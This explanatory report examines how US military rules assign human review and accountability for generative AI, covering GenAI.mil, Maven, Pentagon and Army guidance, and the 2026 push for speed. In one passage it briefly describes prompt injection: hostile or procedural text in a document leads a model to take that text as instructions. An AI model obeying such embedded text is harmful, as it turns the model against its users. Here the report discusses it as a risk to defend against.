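# Human review and accountability in military uses of generative AI

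## Generative AI in armed forces and what human in the loop means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or images in response to a request. Armed forces use it to draft documents, summarise intelligence reports and write computer code, and the United States has also connected it to software that helps staff plan strikes. The US defence department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) offers generative AI to almost its entire workforce of about three million people through one web portal, GenAI.mil. Military rules generally require a person to check the output and take responsibility for the consequences, which is usually called keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase covers several arrangements, and the protection each gives depends on how the software goes wrong, what staff use it for and at what stage the person is involved.

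### How a language model produces text, and falsehoods

Most of these tools are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it follows requests instead of just continuing the text. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a page.

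This procedure does not look up facts at any step. When the training text repeats a fact often, the most likely continuation is usually true. When a fact is rare, recent or secret, the model still produces a plausible continuation, and a wrong grid reference has the same form as a right one. A fluent statement that is false or has no source is called a hallucination. Training can make hallucinations more common if it rewards guesses but not admissions of ignorance. People who write about something they do not understand are often vague or clumsy, but a model's prose can be just as smooth when it is wrong, so readers cannot rely on style to detect errors.

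Developers can reduce the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the request. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promised in its launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that this technique and a link to Google Search would make outputs reliable and hallucinations much rarer. An anonymous defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) disagreed about the web link. The official believed that the portal drew on stored web pages by default, whereas older military tools had used documents chosen by each unit, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Neither the office nor the official offered measurements. Even with retrieval, someone still has to decide which documents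 the model may draw on.

### Three kinds of use

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another, and that people should name the system and application they mean. For human review, the most useful way to sort applications is by what happens when the output is wrong.

Office work is the most common use. Staff told DefenseScoop that they used GenAI.mil for award recommendations, performance reviews, memos and emails. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reports a larger example from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said a model can help draft an annual report to Congress in five hours, instead of the 200 staff hours it would otherwise take. Mistakes in this kind of work mostly waste time or money, or cause embarrassment.

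In intelligence and planning, an error can distort someone's understanding of a situation and then affect decisions. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and social media posts. Palantir says users can query the combined data in plain English. A reservist who used GenAI.mil to produce 60-day training plans told DefenseScoop that the plans were fine but lacked the terms used in military doctrine and contained some generic filler.

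Support to targeting carries the gravest consequences. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, also from Palantir. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses it. A longer version of the story on ArcaMax adds that Maven helps to identify and select targets, pairs them with weapons, and had integrated Anthropic's language model, Claude. In *Written Statement for the Record*, CDAO's head, Stanley (2026), credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, but did not separate the contribution of language models from that of older techniques such as image recognition. Michael described a narrower role to DefenseScoop, in which specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI" and AI could then advise on the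 best time to strike "a target that someone else has selected". Public evidence does not establish how much generative models influence the choice of targets, as opposed to the timing of strikes and the related paperwork.

The categories describe uses, not products. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven now also handles logistics, force readiness and budget data. An office tool can also produce a document on which someone's safety depends. DefenseScoop raised the cases of a risk assessment for a rifle range and a weather analysis for a drone flight.

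### The American rollout

In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO to examine the uses and dangers of generative AI. In late 2024 CDAO announced plans to wind it down. Meanwhile the services had built their own tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. It had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 before it closed in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army developed a rival, CamoGPT, and in April 2025 blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns.

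GenAI.mil went live on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), a CNAS essay by Joshua Marcuse of Google, which supplies Gemini, reports that the launch came 54 days after the Pentagon ordered it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed every member of the department to "incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), while the tool displayed a reminder to double-check everything. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until it fell out with Anthropic over the company's insistence on limits for surveillance and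 autonomous weapons.

The tools are also moving closer to operations. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their products on classified networks (SOAA, *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*). By July a special task force had placed technical experts in operational units to build AI into the units' routines. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) lists the 82nd Airborne Division among the units the task force has helped.

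Some official user counts for GenAI.mil cover everyone who has ever used the platform, while others cover only daily users. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a February 2026 press release, reported more than one million unique users after two months. By April the figure was above 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Michael's June figure of 1.5 million is best understood as people who had used the tool at least once, although he said they were "using AI every day" and *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly reported 1.5 million daily users. Two later official statements support this reading. Later in June, CDAO (2026) wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform, which counts anyone who has ever tried it. In September, deputy undersecretary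 James Mazol put the number who use generative AI "pretty much every day" at about half a million, as *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported.

The current number of GenAI.mil users is uncertain. On 22 September 2026, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had already reported 1.7 million in early July, so either growth stalled over the summer or Mazol repeated an old number. No more than two days after Mazol's remarks were in the news, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that weekly figure to a top defence official. Weekly users cannot outnumber all the people who have ever used the platform, so one of the two figures is out of date or counts something other than individual people. Figures for the size of the workforce also differ. Mazol spoke of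 3 million, Michael of 3.5 million, and Marcuse's statement that 1.7 million is 42 percent of the defence population implies about 4 million.

The starting point also needs correcting. Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, which would make the growth since then about twentyfold. But NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 users by that month. Mazol dated the 80,000 figure to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, which fits NIPRGPT's early numbers better. The 1.7 million figure is about two and a half times NIPRGPT's closing total. That is still fast growth, but many of the new users had probably used a military chatbot before.

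Maven has a smaller, separate user base. Stanley reported over 50,000 users in May 2026, and by September Harper had reported more than 100,000.

### Where the person stands

The loop terminology comes from automatic control and from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human *in* the loop, a person must review or approve each output before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor steps in. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and no one is able to intervene. On a warship, for example, the crew might authorise each air-defence shot, watch the system fire and stop it if necessary, or leave it to deal with missiles that arrive faster than anyone could react.

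Somebody has to use a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, which seems to put a human in the loop, but that person can paste a paragraph into a briefing without reading it closely. Agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out several steps of a task with little prompting, reduce human involvement further. If an agent passes its result straight to the next step, its user is on the loop at best. Staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil by June 2026, according to CDAO.

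A hypothetical case shows where people can be involved. A brigade's intelligence section has forty reports about a river crossing, and the commander wants a plan by evening.

1. Choosing the task. The head of the section decides whether a model should summarise these reports at all, and which files it may search. If the newest reports sit on a network the tool cannot reach, no amount of later care will put them in the summary.
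2. Writing the request. An analyst can limit the model to the last 48 hours, ask for a source for each statement and turn off web material. That last step requires knowing that the setting exists, and the official who criticised GenAI.mil's web link to DefenseScoop doubted that the average user would know to look for it.
3. Checking the output. The summary states that the bridge can carry tanks. A report from Monday supports this, but one from Wednesday describes a cracked span. The sentence reads well and has a genuine source, so the analyst will catch the error only by opening the later report or by already knowing about the damage.
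4. Approving the action. Planners draw a route over the bridge and the commander signs the plan. By now the statement about the bridge has become a line on a map. The commander can ask how the staff know that the bridge will hold, but has no time to read forty reports.
5. Auditing afterwards. An inspector compares the request, the summary and the reports with what happened. This comes too late for the column at the bridge, though it can show whether the choice of files, the request or the check was at fault, provided that the unit kept the records.

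"A human is in the loop" usually means that a person checks the summary or approves the plan, but people who use the phrase often do not say which. The difference matters because the commander who approves the plan may know nothing about how the analyst checked the summary.

The bridge example also illustrates contextual accuracy and accountability, the two concepts on which the case for human review rests. An output is contextually accurate if it is right for the particular situation, mission and moment, not only plausible in general. The statement about the bridge was true on Monday but dangerously wrong by Wednesday. Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The section head, the analyst, the planners and the commander all contributed to the route, and each can blame another unless someone has settled beforehand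 who answers for what.

It is hard to review every output when a system is used on this scale. CDAO counted "tens of millions of prompts" in roughly the first six months of GenAI.mil. Even twenty million is about 100,000 a day, each with an answer that somebody is supposed to check. Many of those checks are trivial, such as rereading an email before sending it. But to check the bridge summary properly, the analyst has to read the forty reports that the model was meant to save them from reading. This takes up most of the time the model saved. If the analyst skips the reading, a responsible officer's name is still on the plan, but nobody has compared the summary with the reports.

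## First view: whoever uses the output must check it and answer for it

The Pentagon's official response to the problem of the forty unread reports is that whoever uses a model's output must check it, and must then answer for the result as if they had written it. Two arguments support this rule. The first is about who can bear blame, and it would apply even to a model that was almost always right. The second is about who can notice that an output does not fit the situation.

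### The argument from accountability

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the defense secretary, proposed ethical principles for military AI. The supporting document for the board's *AI Principles* begins by stating that people have legal rights and obligations, whereas AI systems are tools with no legal or moral agency. A commander cannot give a model an order in the military sense, because an order creates a duty to obey and a model has no duties. Nobody can demote or court-martial a model, and although its developer can retrain it after a mistake, that repairs the model without giving the chain of command anyone to hold to account.

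Military doctrine defines command and control as the authority that "a properly designated commander" exercises over assigned forces. An instruction binds people because a particular person had the authority to give it, and a superior or a court can later ask that person why they gave it. If staff acted directly on a model's output, the output would have the effect of an instruction that nobody gave. So someone must adopt each output that matters as their own before staff act on it.

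Commanders often sign documents they did not write, but the drafter is answerable too. If a captain drafts a route plan for a colonel to sign, the captain could lose a promotion, or worse, for including a bridge he made up. This is part of why the colonel can rely on the draft. A model can't be penalized in this way, so if the captain pastes in its text without taking responsibility for it, the colonel is relying on something that nobody below has vouched for. This is why the official rule makes the first user responsible as well as the officer who signs.

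The rule is also meant to change behaviour beforehand, because people who expect to explain a document have a reason to read it before they send it. The Defense Innovation Board observed that organisations often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, "when it is too late", and urged the Pentagon to establish it from the outset. The Board extended responsibility beyond users, describing it as a nested set that begins with the officials who design, buy and test a system and train people to use it. Commanders and operators are then responsible for how they use the system during hostilities. After the fighting, military justice deals with individuals, and international law can hold the United States responsible as a state.

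The Board held that a commander can fairly answer for using an AI system only with enough information about how the system behaves, relevant training and an understanding of the situation. It compared this condition to consent, which counts only if it is voluntary, intentional and informed. The condition links the duty to answer for the output with the duty to check it, since a person who signs without looking is not informed. The institution also has a duty to train the people who use its tools, and a department that fails to do so has a weaker claim to blame them for the result.

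### The argument from context

A model works from its training data, the user's request and whatever files the software lets it search. The user may also know what the mission is for, which vehicles the unit has and what changed this morning. In the bridge example, an engineer who had seen the cracked span on Wednesday would immediately reject the sentence about tanks.

A generative system can make mistakes because it lacks skill or because it lacks information. In an Army War College commentary, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that a generative system called Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Human review would have helped there, because a planner with a map can correct a wrong distance. But that was one system in 2025, and better models can close gaps in skill. Better reasoning alone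 cannot make up for missing information, such as a cracked bridge span that appears in none of the files the model can reach.

*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025), from the Wharton School's Mack Institute for Innovation Management, contains the most developed example of why context matters when deciding how secret a document is. A satellite image of a field may need no classification, but combining it with the date, time, location and satellite's orbit may make the finished product highly classified, even though each piece was harmless alone. A model that summarizes unclassified files could therefore produce a secret document even if no single sentence in it is secret. Overclassification is also a problem because it delays sharing intelligence with allies. Stiles and Netessine conclude that a human in the loop "will always be necessary" for this work,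 and that the military should test models until their margin of error is acceptably low before using them at all.

The example does not justify "always." Stiles and Netessine did not measure how often people or models misclassify compilations, and they attribute overclassification to human error. The example does show that someone has to judge the whole product, because checking each sentence against its source would miss the problem.

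Their broader claim, which best sums up the official view, is that human involvement is "essential to ensuring both accountability and contextual accuracy". They support it with CDAO's rule that personnel are accountable for what they do with the tools, and with the fact that most frameworks for evaluating generative AI include a human in the loop. That fact shows wide agreement among the people who write frameworks, but it doesn't show that review works. The passage is also mainly about testing. It describes a method in which evaluators have people and machines grade the same sample of outputs, compare the grades statistically, and use the human judgments to calibrate the automated ones. This improves the tool before anyone relies on it, but an organisation could follow the method carefully and still have nobody checking individual outputs, such as a summary sent to an analyst.

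Four months before GenAI.mil opened, Stiles and Netessine also warned of systemic risk, "particularly in cases involving at-scale rollouts" to thousands of staff. A flaw in a shared tool can reach every office that uses it, whereas a clerk's mistake usually stays in one office. They also described errors that are hard to detect, such as prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document as an instruction instead of as material to read. An enemy can plant such text, but an ordinary manual of standard procedures can cause the same confusion by accident because it is full of instructions. They recommended recurring workshops for particular roles, covering the tools' limits and risks of error, and a practice environment with no sensitive data. They also advised managers to plan for a temporary loss of productivity while staff learned.

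The argument from context assumes that the user knows the subject, and this weakness matters more as the number of users grows. An experienced logistician can spot an implausible fuel figure, but people often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar regulation has no local knowledge to check the reply against. Defenders of the official view can still say that this person must read the regulation or leave the answer unused. In that case, though, the protection comes from the regulation, and the user only has to be willing to look it up.

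### From general principles to "distrust and verify"

The Pentagon adopted the Board's five principles, with changes, in February 2020. According to *AI Ethical Principles*, a statement from CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in office work as well as combat. The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* gives the full wording, and two of the principles bear directly on review. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The "traceable" principle requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. The department is to do this through means that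 include transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems too, but the Pentagon removed that word from the draft and added "care". A person can use a tool carefully and still get a bad result, and the adopted text does not settle whether that person must answer for it. The Pentagon also widened the traceability principle. The draft required understanding from "technical experts", while the final version requires it from "relevant personnel", which could include the analyst using the system.

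CDAO's interim guidance on generative AI, issued in 2023, returned to responsibility for outcomes. The office kept the document internal, but a spokesperson summarised it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The guidance held all personnel accountable for "outcomes and decisions made with Gen-AI's assistance". It advised users to verify and cross-check every output, and encouraged them to label documents made with the tools. It did not ban the tools outright, but each part of the department had to document the risks of a particular use, decide which were acceptable and justify that decision. Users could enter only material approved for public release into publicly available chatbots.

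In the spokesperson's summary, users were accountable but were only advised to verify the output. A user who skipped the check might have broken no rule, yet would still answer for the consequences. This is consistent if accountability is meant to motivate checking. It works less well if people underestimate how often the tools are wrong, because then they see little danger in skipping the check.

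In the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), Leonel Garciga, the service's chief information officer, wrote that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Under the memo, users are "not inherently responsible" for what the tool generates, but they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with it. For example, a soldier would not be at fault if a model invented a regulation, but would be at fault for quoting it in a memo.

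Garciga also said that developers and system owners should test the tools in a controlled environment, document the training data, and make sure that users can easily tell which systems rely on generative AI and can accept or reject the output. Holding users responsible would make little sense if the software inserted text without letting them accept or reject it. Commands must identify their developers, owners and users to reduce the remaining risk. The memo discourages commands from banning the tools and directs them to develop a process for weighing benefits against risks. Users should label any document that a tool helped to create, but may decide whether to add a formal citation.

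### How the toolkit assigns roles

In July 2024 CDAO issued a fuller memo, *Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It is not public, and authorised personnel have to request it in writing. That December CDAO publicly released the GenAI Toolkit to put the memo into practice. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes questions for each stage of a project, 33 additional tools for risks specific to generative AI, and a screening guide for deciding whether generative AI suits a task.

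The new toolkit shares its structure and much of its content with an earlier one for AI in general. According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the earlier toolkit sorts the people in a project into those who are responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed. In this scheme, which managers in many industries use, the responsible person by convention does the work and the accountable person answers for it, while others help, give advice or are told about it. CDAO wanted to match each question with the person best placed to answer it, so that a programme manager would not have to know everything or track down specialists.

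The scheme could establish who tested the brigade's summarising tool on old reports, who accepted its error rate and who had to be told about a new fault. This would settle responsibility in advance, as the Board recommended. But the toolkit is for leaders of AI projects, and most people who open GenAI.mil are not leading one. A list of who approved the tool also does not establish who should compare tonight's summary with the reports.

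### Two instructions with more detail

The Pentagon has gone further in two areas where mistakes are either very visible or technically dangerous.

The first is public affairs. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), formally DoD Instruction 5400.19, requires an organisation to have a plan before it uses generative AI to produce information for the public. The plan must establish who will review the output and how the organisation will tell the public about the use of AI. The instruction also suggests that reviewers verify that a statement comes from the person or body named as its source, that the sources are generally considered authoritative, and that no more current source has shown the information to be wrong or outdated. The bridge summary would have failed the last of these checks.

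Staff must also test a tool before they use it, continue to monitor it, and report strange or repetitive outputs together with the prompts that produced them. A notice is compulsory when AI has created content central to the product, but generally only recommended when AI has edited the text. The notice must state that relevant personnel reviewed the material. The organisation may not publish an output if nobody can verify that it is suitable for release. The rule is less strict for public affairs work that stays inside the department, which requires only a "strong justification" that the output will help.

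Personnel are supposed to identify the sources and characteristics of a model's training data, with the vendor's help where necessary. This will be difficult because companies that sell leading models generally publish little about their training data, and a press officer has no independent way to find out.

The Department of War's later memo on a similar subject, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (DTM-26-001, 2026), does not change any of these rules. It forbids staff to cite as authoritative any casualty figures from groups the United States designates as terrorist. The memo does not mention AI, and the department must incorporate it into a different public affairs instruction. It affects AI use indirectly, because someone who checks a machine-drafted statement about a war now has to trace where the casualty figures came from.

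For software, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, makes developers and their teams "fully accountable for the security, functionality, and integrity" of code that they generate or modify with AI. They must treat such code as "unverified input" and give it the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Before the code enters a project, the review must cover security flaws, safety, logical errors, "subtle bugs", licences and possible infringement of intellectual property. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, so investigators can consult that record if the code later fails.

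Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took the instruction to mean that personnel "could be on the hook if things go badly". However, the instruction requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes only when they affect functions critical to security or safety. Other code must also be reviewed, but the instruction doesn't specify that a person must do it, and one of its general tenets is to automate as much as possible. A developer may therefore be fully accountable for code that only other software has examined. This can be acceptable under the official view if the automated tests are good, but the developer is then answering for the choice of tests as much as for the code.

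Some teams use their right to refuse AI output. The head of software modernisation at a Navy warfare centre in Dahlgren told GovCIO Media (*Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*) that developers there have the final say on every AI recommendation and reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This is good evidence that review there is more than a formality. The figure does not show how many faults the developers missed in the remaining 30 percent, or whether they rejected code because it was wrong or merely unsuitable.

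### Which of these texts still apply

Both detailed instructions are in force. The public affairs instruction cites the 2020 principles and the July 2024 memo as authorities, so the Pentagon still treated both as in effect in July 2025. In December 2025 CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still said that the department does not develop or deploy AI inconsistent with the principles, and it directed readers to both toolkits. The Army's memo applies until the service replaces it, rescinds it or turns it into a regulation, and Garciga's office is supposed to review it by 1 October each year.

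The status of the 2023 interim guidance is less clear. CDAO always intended to follow it with something more detailed, and the 2024 memo appears to have replaced it. But Stiles and Netessine were still quoting the interim guidance's statement on accountability as CDAO's position in August 2025.

### Allied wording

American allies use similar language. NATO's 2021 AI strategy repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds that clear human responsibility must apply to ensure accountability. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is somewhat more demanding. It requires clear human responsibility and accountability for the "outcomes" of AI systems, a word the Pentagon had dropped from its own principles. It also calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Neither document was written with widespread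 chatbot use in mind or describes how to check generated text.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, addresses automation bias, a weakness the other texts mostly pass over. People with this bias tend to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. The declaration calls on states to train those who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce this risk. Training those who approve its use is important because a commander may never see the tool and still put too much trust in its output. The declaration is not legally binding. It also assumes that training can reduce automation bias, which needs to be tested against evidence of how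 reviewers behave.

### "Verify" without a method

The most immediate objection to the official view is that its general texts require verification without defining it. An analyst with the bridge summary could reread it for anything odd, open the report cited for each statement, or read all forty reports. Each could count as verification, but the first two would miss the cracked span, and the third would use up most of the time the tool saved. An analyst who did any of the three could claim to have followed the rule, so it gives a commander little reason for confidence and an investigator little basis for deciding who was careless.

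Defenders of the guidance reply that a single method for the whole department would be worse, because a press officer, a programmer and an intelligence analyst make different mistakes and have different sources to check against. American diplomats gave the same reason in 2016 for the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, arguing that no "one-size-fits-all" standard could suit every system and setting. The texts on generative AI follow this principle. CDAO designed its toolkit for a "federated approach", the 2023 guidance encouraged the services to publish stricter rules of their own, and the public affairs instruction allows each organisation to replace the standard decision tables with its own if these are at least as restrictive. Lower-level guidance does exist, such as a Department of Defense guide to code generation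 that sets out usage patterns, boundaries and ways to validate what the tools produce.

This reply holds up where someone has done the delegated work. The public affairs and software instructions show that the Pentagon can describe a check in usable terms, and that this need not prevent people from using the tools. The reply is weaker for the most common uses. For memos, performance reviews and summaries, the published guidance adds little to "verify" and "cross-check", though the restricted 2024 memo may contain more. Local commanders are free to fill the gap, but they need time to prepare and some knowledge of how the models fail, and the hurried launch of GenAI.mil gave them little time. If the head of the brigade's intelligence section has not already decided how many of the forty reports an analyst must open, the analyst will have to decide that evening, while the commander waits for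 the plan.

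## Second view: wide and fast use comes first, with control by commanders and testing

Officials who want fast, widespread use of AI consider a late plan about as dangerous as a wrong one, because an enemy can use the time spent checking it. They still want people in control, but they rely less on someone reading each output and more on testing systems, training users and holding commanders responsible for the results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Donald Trump both issued orders based on this view in 2026.

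### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January, Hegseth signed a memo that the Department of War (2026) released three days later as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it he told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk.

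The memo set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and six months for a first demonstration. One project, GenAI.mil, is to offer leading commercial models at every level of classification. Another is to develop agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

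Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, contracting and security authorisation, as well as "test and evaluation and certification". According to Air University, he said the Pentagon now treats barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot add their own restrictions.

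The public text does not mention human judgment or the review of outputs. It uses "accountable" for project leaders and small teams who must deliver quickly. Its passage on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's earlier label for its ethical principles, is about suppliers' usage policies and ideological bias in models. Hegseth did not repeal those principles, but he told CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the memo. The board could probably waive most of the Pentagon's rules on checking generated text because they are policy, not statute, but Hegseth did not name human review as a blocker.

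### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security bureaucracy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. Agencies must make the most advanced models "broadly available" to staff "without delay". They must also test systems rigorously and ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump gave officials 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a training curriculum, and 90 days to write a new governance policy and revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The memorandum therefore gives testing and training a firmer place than Hegseth's strategy does.

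The memorandum states that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command, but the obligations it attaches to this sentence concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. A commander who relied on a false statement about a bridge would breach none of these obligations and would have to answer under ordinary military rules instead. The memorandum uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it, and never uses "human judgment". The closest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition without approving any outputs.

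Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred some uses of AI and required human oversight of others that it classed as high-impact. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Trump defended the change by saying that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and left troops without the best technology.

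### Why speed might make forces safer

The military argument for speed goes back to the Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Whoever completes the cycle faster forces the opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. Suppose a missile launcher fires and drives away within fifteen minutes. A staff that takes twenty minutes to confirm the launcher's position will strike an empty field, however careful it is, while one that takes five has ten minutes left to check again for civilians and hit the launcher.

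Whether anyone uses those ten minutes to look again depends on the commander. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) favour wider use of AI in military planning, but in *Beyond Targeting* they warn that capable systems may lead leaders to keep demanding faster decisions from fewer people. Gary Corn, once a senior lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the issue is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", and that the present approach is to sprint.

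Users find faults that testers miss, which is a better argument for rapid use in offices than Boyd's. His argument has little to do with performance reviews and award recommendations, which make up much of the work on GenAI.mil. Hegseth wants to put tools in operators' hands and collect feedback "within days not years". Soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and developers working with them improved it. At other times operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This depends on users who can recognise a bad result and developers who work closely enough with them to hear about it. Maven's developers attended exercises with the soldiers, but developers can't do that for every office that uses a chatbot.

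Supporters also object to comparing AI with a perfect human process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared people with machines in July 2026 and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

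These cases show that human review can fail, and in the *Vincennes* case make things worse, but they don't show that AI would have done better in general. The bombers over Belgrade hit the building they had been sent to hit, but the intelligence behind the target was wrong. A faster system using the same intelligence would have produced the same strike sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also note that armed forces understand the flaws of their existing procedures relatively well, while the flaws of AI systems are newer and harder to predict.

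The remaining argument is about how best to use people's limited attention. An analyst who must check two hundred trivial outputs a day may have little concentration left for an important one. Experts could instead test a system on thousands of cases before release, establish where it fails and teach users to watch for those failures. Some evidence suggests that training helps. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy a target identification task, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The study does not prove that military training caused the difference, and the cadets were volunteers answering a survey rather than officers working to a deadline.

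This alternative to checking every output depends on the quality of the tests and training that officials provide. In May 2026 Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one user in forty. SOAA notes that early users had reported receiving no training or guidance. Trump ordered more testing five months after Hegseth had listed it among the blockers. The two orders are compatible if Hegseth objected only to slow procedures, but a 30-day deadline for each new model leaves little time to find out how the model fails on military tasks.

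Maven's history suggests that testing does not have to be slow. The Army ran it on a 90-day cycle of development, exercises and feedback, and a separate company evaluated it continuously. Even so, the first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and Maven did not become central to the corps that developed it until 2022. By comparison, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil 54 days after ordering it.

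### Twenty people against two thousand

The evidence supporters cite most often comes from that corps, the Army's XVIII Airborne, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell drew on more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

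The corps developed this capability in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out those they could not lawfully strike, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Maven gathered sensor data, highlighted objects in images for analysts and passed requests electronically to the people who had to approve them. Without it, staff did much of this by hand.

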